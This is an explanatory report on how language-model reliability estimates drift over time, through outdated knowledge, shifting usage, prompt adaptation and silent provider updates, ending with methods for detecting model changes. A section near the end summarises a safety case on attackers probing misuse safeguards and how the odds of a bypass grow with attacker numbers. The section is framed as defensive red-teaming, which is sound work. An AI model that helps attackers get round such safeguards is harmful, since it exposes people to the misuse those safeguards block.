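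In another example, a GPT-4o snapshot with an official cutoff in October 2023 did not at first identify any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a system prompt told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, because October press reports had discussed a November visit. The snapshot's release date is a firmer limit on its knowledge, because its weights do not change after release.

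### Questions about tomorrow's news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) tested eight models on five years of news. Its benchmark, Daily Oracle, contains 31,510 questions that GPT models wrote from articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Each is worded as if the event it covers had not happened yet, for example what price range a new phone will have. Of the questions, 16,783 are true/false and 14,727 are multiple-choice with four options.

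Over the period, the models' average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.68% to 50.74%, a loss of 13.9 percentage points, or 21.55% in relative terms. Their average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 58.30% to 51.69%, a loss of 6.6 points, or 11.33% in relative terms.

Refusals account for part of the true/false result because Dai and colleagues counted them as errors. Two Mistral AI models refused so often that they scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Between the yearly averages for 2020 and 2024, scores fell by an average of 11.9 points across all eight models, or 9.5 points without those two.

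A larger problem with reading these numbers as a decline in forecasting skill is that the training text may contain some of the answers. A question about 2020, for example, does not test forecasting in a model whose training text runs to 2023. The fall therefore reflects both fewer remembered answers and any loss of forecasting skill.

One way to separate the two is to look only at years after a model's cutoff. GPT-3.5, with a cutoff in September 2021, has the longest such period. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 50.4% in 2021 to 44.4% in 2022, around the cutoff. It was 41.5% in 2023 and 43.1% in 2024, a net loss of only about one more point over two years. On true/false questions it lost about three points between 2022 and 2024. For this one old model, most of the multiple-choice loss appears to have come abruptly, when the answers stopped being in the training text.

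Other models' accuracy declined over the years before their cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff in April 2024, scored 81.2% on true/false questions about 2020 and 74.4% on those about 2023. Dai and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to training data containing less text about recent events.

The study lacks an up-to-date model for comparison, like the one Lazaridou and colleagues trained, so it can't rule out that the later questions are simply harder. The GPT models that wrote the questions also changed after September 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that a small 2021 classifier, trained on earlier questions and given no news, could reach up to 80% on the multiple-choice questions, so many answers can evidently be guessed from the wording. This shortcut would not cause a decline if it worked equally well every year, but it makes the accuracy figures weak evidence of real forecasting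 ability.

### Revised medical guidelines

News questions are mostly about new events, but an old question whose answer has changed is more dangerous. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a 721-question test for this, TempoMed-Bench, from more than 20,000 articles classed as medical guidelines. They used language models to link successive guidelines from the same organization and find recommendations that had changed. Each question's options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

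GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time and the outdated one 15.05% of the time. It chose one of the two other wrong answers 2.87% of the time, so most of its wrong recommendations had once been right. GPT-4.1 chose the current recommendation about as often, at 71.11%.

Accuracy declined roughly in a straight line as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because fewer people have cited them yet. That fits what Cheng's group found about old copies of Wikipedia. But the 721 questions cover 19 years of guidelines, an average of about 38 questions per year. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error for a single year is about 15 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate drop at the cutoff.

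The models were even worse at recalling what earlier guidelines had said. When a question named the older guideline and its year, they were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. The researchers also asked whether a statement agreed with the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched its answers at the right time in only 3.64% of cases, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78%.

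### Old facts, new facts and one model over time

TempoMed-Bench tested GPT-5 on facts of different ages, all in the same period. GPT-5's poorer results on a 2022 guideline than on a 2012 one show how well its training text covered each year. The slope in these results therefore doesn't show whether, or how fast, GPT-5 gets worse as it stays in service.

Tests on events after the cutoff come closer to following a model over time. A model with frozen weights and no search will answer a question about a 2024 event much the same way in 2024 and 2026, so researchers can simulate two years of aging without waiting. However, Dai and colleagues note that too little time had passed since most of their models' cutoffs for a thorough analysis.

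To predict the tax firm's reliability from such a result, we also need to know what share of its requests the changes affect, as with the new tax law. That share is close to 100% in a test with only news questions, so the same drop in accuracy on affected questions would matter far more there than for a service whose users mostly ask about settled matters.

GPT-3.5's multiple-choice results suggest that accuracy on new facts falls in one step at the cutoff. If so, a model two years out of date is hardly worse on a given new fact than one six months out of date. The reliability estimate still becomes outdated, even for a pinned snapshot that never changes, because new facts accumulate and affect a growing share of requests.

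### Code for outdated software libraries

Programmers usually call functions from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. A library's maintainers may rename or remove functions in a new version, so a language model that learned the old version can write code that won't run with the new one.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) compares models' accuracy on functions that changed between versions of popular Python libraries with their accuracy on functions that stayed the same. For most models, accuracy on the changing functions was lower for newer versions, while accuracy on the stable functions was nearly the same across versions. The stable functions serve as a control, which makes it unlikely that questions about newer versions are harder in general.

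Outdated code often works for a while because maintainers usually mark a function as deprecated, a warning to stop using it, before they remove it. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), one method produced working code for 74.39% of tasks when deprecated functions were allowed, but its score was 29.27 points lower when they were not. A company that tests the code only by running it would record the higher figure, and much of that code could break when the maintainers remove the old functions.

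Sometimes the correct answer is an older one. A programmer who maintains an old system needs code for the version installed there, and a customer who corrects a 2024 tax return needs the 2024 deduction. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) therefore runs generated code with both older and newer library versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a test in which leading models succeeded in only 48% to 51% of tasks that specified a version. It also cites evidence that retrieving documentation for functions that were not in the models' training data improved results by up to 13.5%, but cautions that a model may not follow the correct documentation even when it is provided.

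Programmers often don't specify which version of a library to use. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examines whether the versions that models choose in these cases are secure and can be installed. A version considered safe when a model was trained may since have been found to contain a security hole.

### Errors that search removes and errors that remain

Search works best when the model lacks a fact that has only one version. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) used questions about news from November and December 2025, after the models' training, so that no model could answer from memory. Strong models can answer a large portion of FreshQA, an older test of changing facts whose questions stay the same, without any search, so a high score there does not show that a model is up to date. Accuracy on the new questions ranged from about 10% to 90% across models, search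 software and limits on the number of searches, so the best systems found most of the missing facts. However, *LiveNewsBench* excluded questions whose answers might change again, so the models seldom had to choose between an old answer and a new one.

Search helps less when old and new answers both remain online. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected questions about fast-changing facts from three earlier tests.

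| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

The percentages imply a test of 144 questions, so the margin of error for GPT-5.4 with search is about 7.5 points either way. Many of the questions were chosen by earlier researchers because leading models failed them, so ordinary requests should be easier. Newer models had the same problem in the tax trial by Han and colleagues, where GPT-6 with search got a third of returns wrong, though some of those errors may have been calculation mistakes.

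Hu and colleagues traced the errors of the two best models to their causes. They first checked whether the search had found the necessary information. Then they gave the model only the correct sources and asked again. If it now answered correctly, they added the other search results back in. If it then failed, the extra pages had misled it. Misleading pages were the main cause of failure, ahead of failed searches.

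A rule such as "trust the newest page" doesn't solve the problem. In one example, two sound engineers shared the record for Album of the Year awards until February 2024. An old page that names them was correct when it was written. An unreliable site may republish the same claim in 2026 with a new date, while another page from 2026 may correctly name Taylor Swift as the record holder, but only among performing artists.

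The medical results are similar. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to two research agents, programs that let a model search for and read sources. The largest gain in accuracy, 14.14 percentage points, was on questions about superseded guidelines. On current guidelines, accuracy changed by between −3.15 and +5.6 points. These changes are uncertain because GPT-5 without an agent scored 79.7% in this comparison and 70.69% in the main test, a larger difference than any of the changes. In one failure the researchers examined, the agent found the correct guideline, but conflicting web pages apparently led the model to the wrong answer.

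In the Daily Oracle experiments, Dai and colleagues gave models up to five news articles per question, and accuracy still declined over the years. This is weaker evidence against search than it appears, because the articles were published before the event and so usually could not contain the answer. Old articles sometimes made one model, Llama 3 8B, less accurate than it was with no articles.

When the models received the article each question was based on, accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on questions from later years. Dai and colleagues attribute this decline to outdated language inside the models. Lazaridou's group found no such decline in their reading test, which compared an older and a newer model on the same questions. That comparison is cleaner, although it covers a gap of only one year. Harder questions in later years could explain the difference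 between the two results.

Search also can't help if the model doesn't use it. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) reports that models struggle to decide when they need fresh information, and that questions get harder the more often their answers change. Many requests give no hint that time matters. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on an outdated US standard without mentioning that it was old, and overlooked a stricter European limit from 2024. The tax firm could avoid this kind of error by forcing a search for every question about an amount or a deadline.

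The firm would then have to test the search tool along with the model. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with search tools from other companies than with its own. The firm would also have to keep its answer key up to date. Of the wrong reference answers that Hu and colleagues found in existing tests, 86% were wrong because the facts or the supporting web pages had changed. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial research, stores a database query with each question, and the testers rerun the query to get the current answer to the same question.

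## Usage records that show how requests change after release

The tax firm's influx of freelancers is hypothetical, but companies that run chatbots publish records of how real requests change. New users can arrive, and users can ask for different things, hand over whole tasks instead of asking single questions, or learn to word their requests to suit the model. Any of these changes can make a reliability estimate wrong even if the facts and the system stay the same.

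### ChatGPT's users and what they ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. A language model classified a representative sample of conversations, so no person had to read them. Requests unrelated to work rose from 53% of all requests to more than 70%, with most of the increase in a single year. Work requests also grew, to 3.4 times their earlier number, while other requests grew eightfold.

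More than two thirds of the growth in non-work requests came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, rather than from new users joining. A company that tracked only who was signing up would have missed most of the shift.

OpenAI has since continued the series under the name Signals. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, describes the version that OpenAI released in October 2026, which covers a million requests a month from adults. A language model sorts the requests into 23 labels and then seven topics.

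| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| The other three topics together | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| Related to work, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

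The combined share of ChatGPT requests for writing and technical help fell by 21.6 percentage points in 26 months, an average of about 0.8 points a month. At that rate, the shift in topics could in the worst case make a reliability estimate for ChatGPT as a whole wrong by more than two points within three months, though the actual error would probably be far smaller.

Requests also change at an uneven pace, partly because new features create new requests. The share of requests involving media rose to 7.8% after OpenAI released an image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026). That share had been rising since the start of the year, so the release may not account for the whole increase.

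OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now write to it mainly in a language other than English. A test with only English questions would provide little evidence about the answers most users get.

Signals covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. The fall in technical requests may therefore partly reflect programmers moving to Codex. OpenAI also adds random noise to protect privacy and withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer weighted requests, so the rarest kinds of request, which a test is most likely to have missed, don't appear.

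Usage figures for past months can change between releases. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes that OpenAI restated earlier months when it enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 requests to a million. In the new series, the non-work share rises from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026, but the 2025 study had already put it above 70% by June 2025. Joining the old series to the new one would therefore show a recent fall in non-work use, although it rose over the period in both. The discrepancy probably comes from which requests OpenAI sampled, because the new release reuses the old classifier instructions and samples this large vary little by chance.

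### From single questions to delegated tasks

Anthropic publishes a similar series on the use of Claude, called the Economic Index. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and from its API, which other companies' programs use to send requests, and used Claude to classify them. Between November 2025 and one week in February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The combined share of the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%.

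That is a seven-point shift in three months, but some of it may reverse. Students in several countries were on winter break during the February sample, and a wave of new, more casual users began arriving at about the same time. Two one-week samples are too few to show whether the change is seasonal or part of a longer trend.

Continuous sampling, which Anthropic (2026) adopted for its June 2026 report, shows how large the regular cycles in usage are. Personal use makes up around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends, a difference twice as large as the change from November to February. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A tax firm that takes its test questions from May's logs would therefore be sampling a quiet period, and customers may ask different questions in the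 last days before a deadline.

The same report describes a change in how people work with the model. In Claude Code, Claude acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post or article contains a single human request, while the median conversation that produces one in Anthropic's other products has 13 rounds of exchange. Users generally leave more decisions to the model in Claude Code, and about two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more when they do the same tasks, rather than from a different mix of tasks.

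A table of task shares would miss this change, because it counts a blog post as the same task either way. Reliability can still fall. An agent that needs 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, completes all 20 without an error only 82% of the time. An agent that checks its own work can do better. But a person who exchanges 13 messages with the model has many chances to notice a mistake, while someone who sends one request sees only the result.

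*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest outside the original audience of software developers. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A test designed to match the requests users made in January 2026 would have included few such tasks.

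Outside researchers have found a similar trend without relying on a provider's summaries. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different paper from the OpenAI study of the same title), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The share of conversations in which people delegated a task rose from less than 20% in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% in late 2025.

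The earlier OpenAI study seems to contradict this, since it found that requests for a finished output became less common than questions in the year to July 2025. But it counted messages instead of conversations, covered ChatGPT users worldwide, and gave its classifier different instructions. The newer study recruited all its participants from one crowdsourcing website, and two-thirds of them were male. Both studies may be right about what they measured, but neither measured how often the tax firm's own customers delegate.

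Developers who have no logs of their own sometimes use public collections of conversations. The best known is WildChat, which began with about a million ChatGPT conversations and later grew to 4.8 million, collected by offering free access through a separate website. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared it with their donated histories and found that it overstates the share of programming requests by a factor of four to seven. If programming really makes up 5% of requests, a test with WildChat's proportions would give it 20% to 35% of the weight from the first day, before any drift.

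The unit of counting can distort the weights just as badly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) covers 100 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, which passed through OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies' models. Token counts are a natural measure of computing work, but they give long tasks more weight. In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median, so one app has the weight of about 15 explanations. A firm that wants to know how many customers get a wrong answer should count requests.

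### Wording that changes with the model

People also adjust to the system they use. *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested this with nearly 1,900 participants. Each participant had ten attempts to write a prompt that would make an image generator reproduce a target image. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which.

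People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, and they wrote longer, more descriptive prompts. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran prompts from one group through the other group's model. They attributed about half of the gain to the better model and half to the better prompts. In a third group, a language model rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. This removed 58% of the advantage over DALL-E 2, so software around a model can undo much of what its users have learned.

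A company that ran its old DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 would have seen only about half the improvement that users got. Tests built from old prompts can likewise underestimate how well a new language model will work once people adapt to it. Tests with simple, generic wording can instead overestimate performance, because they miss any loss that occurs when prompts refined for the old model work less well on its replacement.

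The experiment probably overstates how much the tax firm's customers would adapt. Its participants could see at once how far each image was from the target and had nine more tries. A customer who receives a wrong figure for a deduction usually can't tell it is wrong, so they can't learn from the error.

Usage records also suggest that experience helps users succeed. In Anthropic's February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Experienced users bring different tasks, so Anthropic compared people within the same narrowly defined task, which reduced the gap to about three points. After also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about four points.

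Longer-term users may have been better at the outset, and those who had little success may have left before Anthropic took its sample. Claude also judged which conversations were successful, and it may have missed the same kinds of mistakes it made in its answers. If the gap between longer-term users and newcomers is real, though, its effect on an overall estimate is modest. With a gap of four points, average success falls by 1.2 points if the share of newcomers grows by 30 percentage points.

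OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The second figure is weaker evidence of change than it seems, because it is a running total that can only go up. Even so, someone who has found the tax assistant reliable on simple questions may well bring it harder ones.

### Reweighting an old test

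A firm can correct its reliability estimate without retesting the model when only the proportions of known tasks change. For example, a bank's assistant might handle the same three kinds of request as before, but in different proportions.

| Kind of request | Accuracy in the test | Share at the time of the test | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances and fees | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| Disputed card payments | 90% | 30% | 30% |
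| Loans | 70% | 10% | 30% |

The average at the time of the test was 0.6 × 98% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.8%. With the new shares it is 0.4 × 98% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%, or 87.2%. The model has not changed, but the share of wrong answers has risen from 7.2% to 12.8%.

In general, let aₖ be the measured accuracy on requests of kind k, pₖ their share in the test and qₖ their share now. The corrected estimate is

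R = Σₖ qₖ · aₖ

Statisticians call this reweighting, because it amounts to giving each old test question of kind k a weight of qₖ/pₖ. In the example, each loan question now counts as three questions and each balance question as two thirds of one.

The correction takes little work but makes the estimate less precise. If the bank's test had 1,000 questions in the original proportions, the 92.8% had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The corrected 87.2% has a margin of about 2.9 points, because almost a third of it now comes from only 100 loan questions. The bank can reduce the margin to about 1.9 points by grading another 200 loan questions, which makes the estimate as precise as one from a new test of 1,000 questions in the new proportions.

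Reweighting fails when the test contained no requests of some kind, because pₖ is then zero, the weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no measured accuracy to put into the formula. Suppose customers start sending photographs of documents, which make up 5% of requests, while the other kinds keep their new proportions relative to each other. The old test covers the other 95% of requests, with an accuracy of 87.2%. The bank can conclude only that overall accuracy is between 82.8%, if the assistant fails on every photograph, and 87.8%, if it handles every photograph correctly. To narrow that range, the bank has to test the assistant on photographs.

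Reweighting also assumes that accuracy within each kind of request has stayed the same. This assumption fails when newer users word their loan questions badly, when people ask an agent to complete the whole application instead of explaining one clause, or when a new lending law takes effect. Finer categories help with the first two problems but leave fewer test questions in each category, and reweighting can't correct for the effect of a new law.

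The bank needs to calculate each category's share of requests from its own logs, sorted by the same rules as its test questions. Published usage reports can't replace those figures. OpenAI's "practical guidance" topic, for example, includes both tutoring and fitness advice, and a model can be much better at one than the other. The reports also rarely include error rates. Without the accuracy for each topic, nobody can tell from Signals whether the typical ChatGPT answer became more or less reliable as writing's share of use fell.

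Anthropic has gone further than most providers in connecting usage records to reliability. Its January 2026 report, based on conversations from November 2025, added a measure of how successful Claude is at its tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic produced the measure by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts. This can show which kinds of conversation go badly, but it is not the same as having an expert, such as an accountant, check the answers.

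### Attackers who look for failures

People who want a model's help with something harmful search for its weak points, which ordinary users run into by accident. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and pay testers to try to get around them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that a safeguard's effectiveness can change after release as the number of adversaries grows.

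If each attacker independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds is about 10%. With 2,000 attackers it is about 86%, even though the safeguard is unchanged. Attackers also learn from one another, so one success can raise everyone's chances. Reweighting does not correct for this, because attackers concentrate on whatever requests work, including kinds that the testers never tried.

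Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep searching for weaknesses while the system is in service, using the same sources that attackers would use. The developer uses the results to estimate risk one month ahead and acts before the estimate crosses a preset limit. The one-month figure, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary, represents the time a developer needs to repair a safeguard or restrict access. A developer that needs longer must forecast further ahead and allow for more attackers and what they learn in the meantime.

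## Outside tests of whether a hosted model has changed

A reliability estimate can also fail because the provider has changed the model, even if the facts and the requests stay the same. In the best-known study of this, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had become worse, and the paper seemed to confirm this.

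Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test of identifying primes were prime, so a model would score 100% by calling every number prime and zero by calling every number composite. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime too, while the June snapshot called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, the models listed the divisors to try and then gave an answer without trying them.

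A revised version of the paper tested GPT-4 on both primes and composites and found 84% accuracy in March and 51% in June. On an even mix, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the June figure fits the criticism. The March figure fits less well. If the March snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall score of 84% implies about 70% on the composites, whereas a model that always answered "prime" would get every composite wrong. The choice of composites may explain the difference, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, and those are the easy ones.

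### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does with a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in a first stage of training that takes months and developers don't repeat. Developers regularly change its behavior through fine-tuning, a later and much cheaper stage of training on examples and graded answers. Behavior should therefore vary far more than capability. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence in the 2023 results that GPT-4 had lost any capability.

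That is little help to someone who relies on a reliability estimate, because the estimate measures how the system answers real requests, not how it could have answered better-worded ones. The 2023 study also gives an example of a harmless change that can break an application. The June snapshot of GPT-4 added explanatory text around the code it wrote, and the researchers counted such output as a failure because it would not run as written. They did not check whether the code itself was right. A program that runs the output directly will crash on extra text that a person could ignore.

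*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of failure at Tursio, a company whose software turns questions about business data into database queries. Tursio had refined its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed all its tests. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred less, so unlike GPT-4-32k, it did not sort results by date when a question only mentioned a trend over time. After Tursio rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test, so it had already been capable of doing so. The comparison favors the old model, though, because Tursio had fitted the prompts to it and a new model could at best equal its perfect score.

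Newer models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared model and human grades, from 0 to 3, of how relevant a passage is to a search query. The prompts stayed fixed and only the model version changed. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade in 56% of cases on one data set and 60% on another, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, matched it in 36% and 39%. With a second prompt, which splits the job into a list of smaller questions, the same switch raised the match from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%. A developer who tested only one prompt and assumed the other would change in the same direction would have been wrong.

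With the simple prompt, 28.0% of all grades went from right to wrong in that switch, nearly half of those GPT-4o Mini had right. About 7% of all grades went from wrong to right, which partly offset the loss. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but accuracy could not then have fallen by 20 points. Switching from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash brought a much smaller loss of 2.3%.

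Researchers call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of models whose weights are public. The old versions solved between 121 and 296 of 500 programming problems, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those solved problems. In another test, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. None of the warning signs Sheng and Lu tried, such as low confidence, identified the affected questions in advance for every kind of task.

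All these studies compared versions that their developers had openly labeled as different. A firm that requested the March snapshot of GPT-4 in June 2023 still got the March snapshot. The 2023 study therefore showed that behavior can change a lot between versions, but it did not detect a silent update.

### Why identical requests get different answers

To detect a silent update, an outsider has to compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider at one address, to which programs send requests. If an outsider sends the same request every day, the answers differ even when nobody has changed the model, so a different answer alone doesn't show that there was an update.

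Some of this variation is deliberate. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that endpoints still give varying answers at temperature 0. The main reason is that the load on the server varies, according to a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes from the company's work. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can affect the order in which the chips add numbers, and the order matters because computers round after each step. For example, a computer that keeps three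 digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s first.

Such rounding errors slightly shift the probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the shift can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Providers also spread requests over different chips and software, which adds variation.

A provider can prevent most of this variation by using routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, but these routines are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of mostly 25% to 45% for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. As long as most providers prefer speed, an outside tester needs statistics to tell a changed model from an unchanged one whose outputs vary.

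### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. One collection comes from a reference, such as the endpoint a month ago, and the other from the endpoint today. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If nothing has changed, answers from different collections should resemble each other as much as answers from the same one. The test therefore computes

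distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The tester uses a permutation test to judge whether the distance is too large to be due to chance. They mix the two collections, split them at random many times and compute the distance for each split. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

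With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of alterations such as rounded weights (quantization). Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. The output of 11 endpoints differed from that of Meta's published weights. For some, the difference was larger than if the provider had substituted an entirely different model. The comparison does not show when these differences arose, because it used Meta's weights as the reference and not an earlier sample from the same endpoint.

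The test is weaker in other conditions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used it on three smaller models. It detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and often hardly more than the 5% expected from false alarms. It worked better on two larger Llama models, but not when only a fifth of the answers came from the altered version.

### Log-probability tracking

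Text reveals only which token the software drew. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually as logarithms, and these contain much more information. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them in a very cheap test:

1. Send the endpoint a prompt that consists of the single letter "x", and request one token of output with the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of these.
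2. Repeat the call several times, because the values fluctuate.
3. For each candidate token, average the log-probability over the calls. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Do the same at a later date, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
5. Run a permutation test to find out how often random regrouping of the calls gives a difference at least as large.

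In symbols, with m candidate tokens and average log-probabilities aᵢ before and bᵢ after, the difference is

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.20, −2.00 and −3.50 last week and −0.25, −1.80 and −3.70 this week. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.20, so their mean, S, is 0.15. If only 3 of 1,000 random regroupings give an S of 0.15 or more, the endpoint has probably changed.

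Fine-tuning and quantization typically alter weights throughout a model, so its response to any prompt shifts a little. Prompting with a meaningless letter can therefore reveal a change in, say, the model's tax advice. Gao and colleagues had seen the same effect when they fine-tuned a Llama model on code and detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Longer prompts improved the new test by only about one percentage point.

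To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned some, added random noise to others, and deleted part of the weights in the rest. They also tested two competing methods on these versions, model equality testing and a comparison of the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

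| Method | Overall score | Smallest share of deleted weights it detected reliably | Yearly cost per endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The overall score is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs assume that the tester sends each prompt hourly at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions in the overall score is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is clear. Log-probability tracking usually detected a model after a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters a model much less.

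### How often hosted models changed

Because the test is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could run it every hour for more than four months in 2025 on 189 endpoints from ten providers. They needed a strict threshold because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run hourly, would raise about 440 false alarms per endpoint each year. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before and recorded a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

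They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints over a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the share of endpoints still unchanged after t years is e^(−λt). At 0.86 changes a year, 42% would be unchanged after one year, and half would have changed within about ten months.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Unchanged after a year at that rate |
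|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 43% |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 70% |
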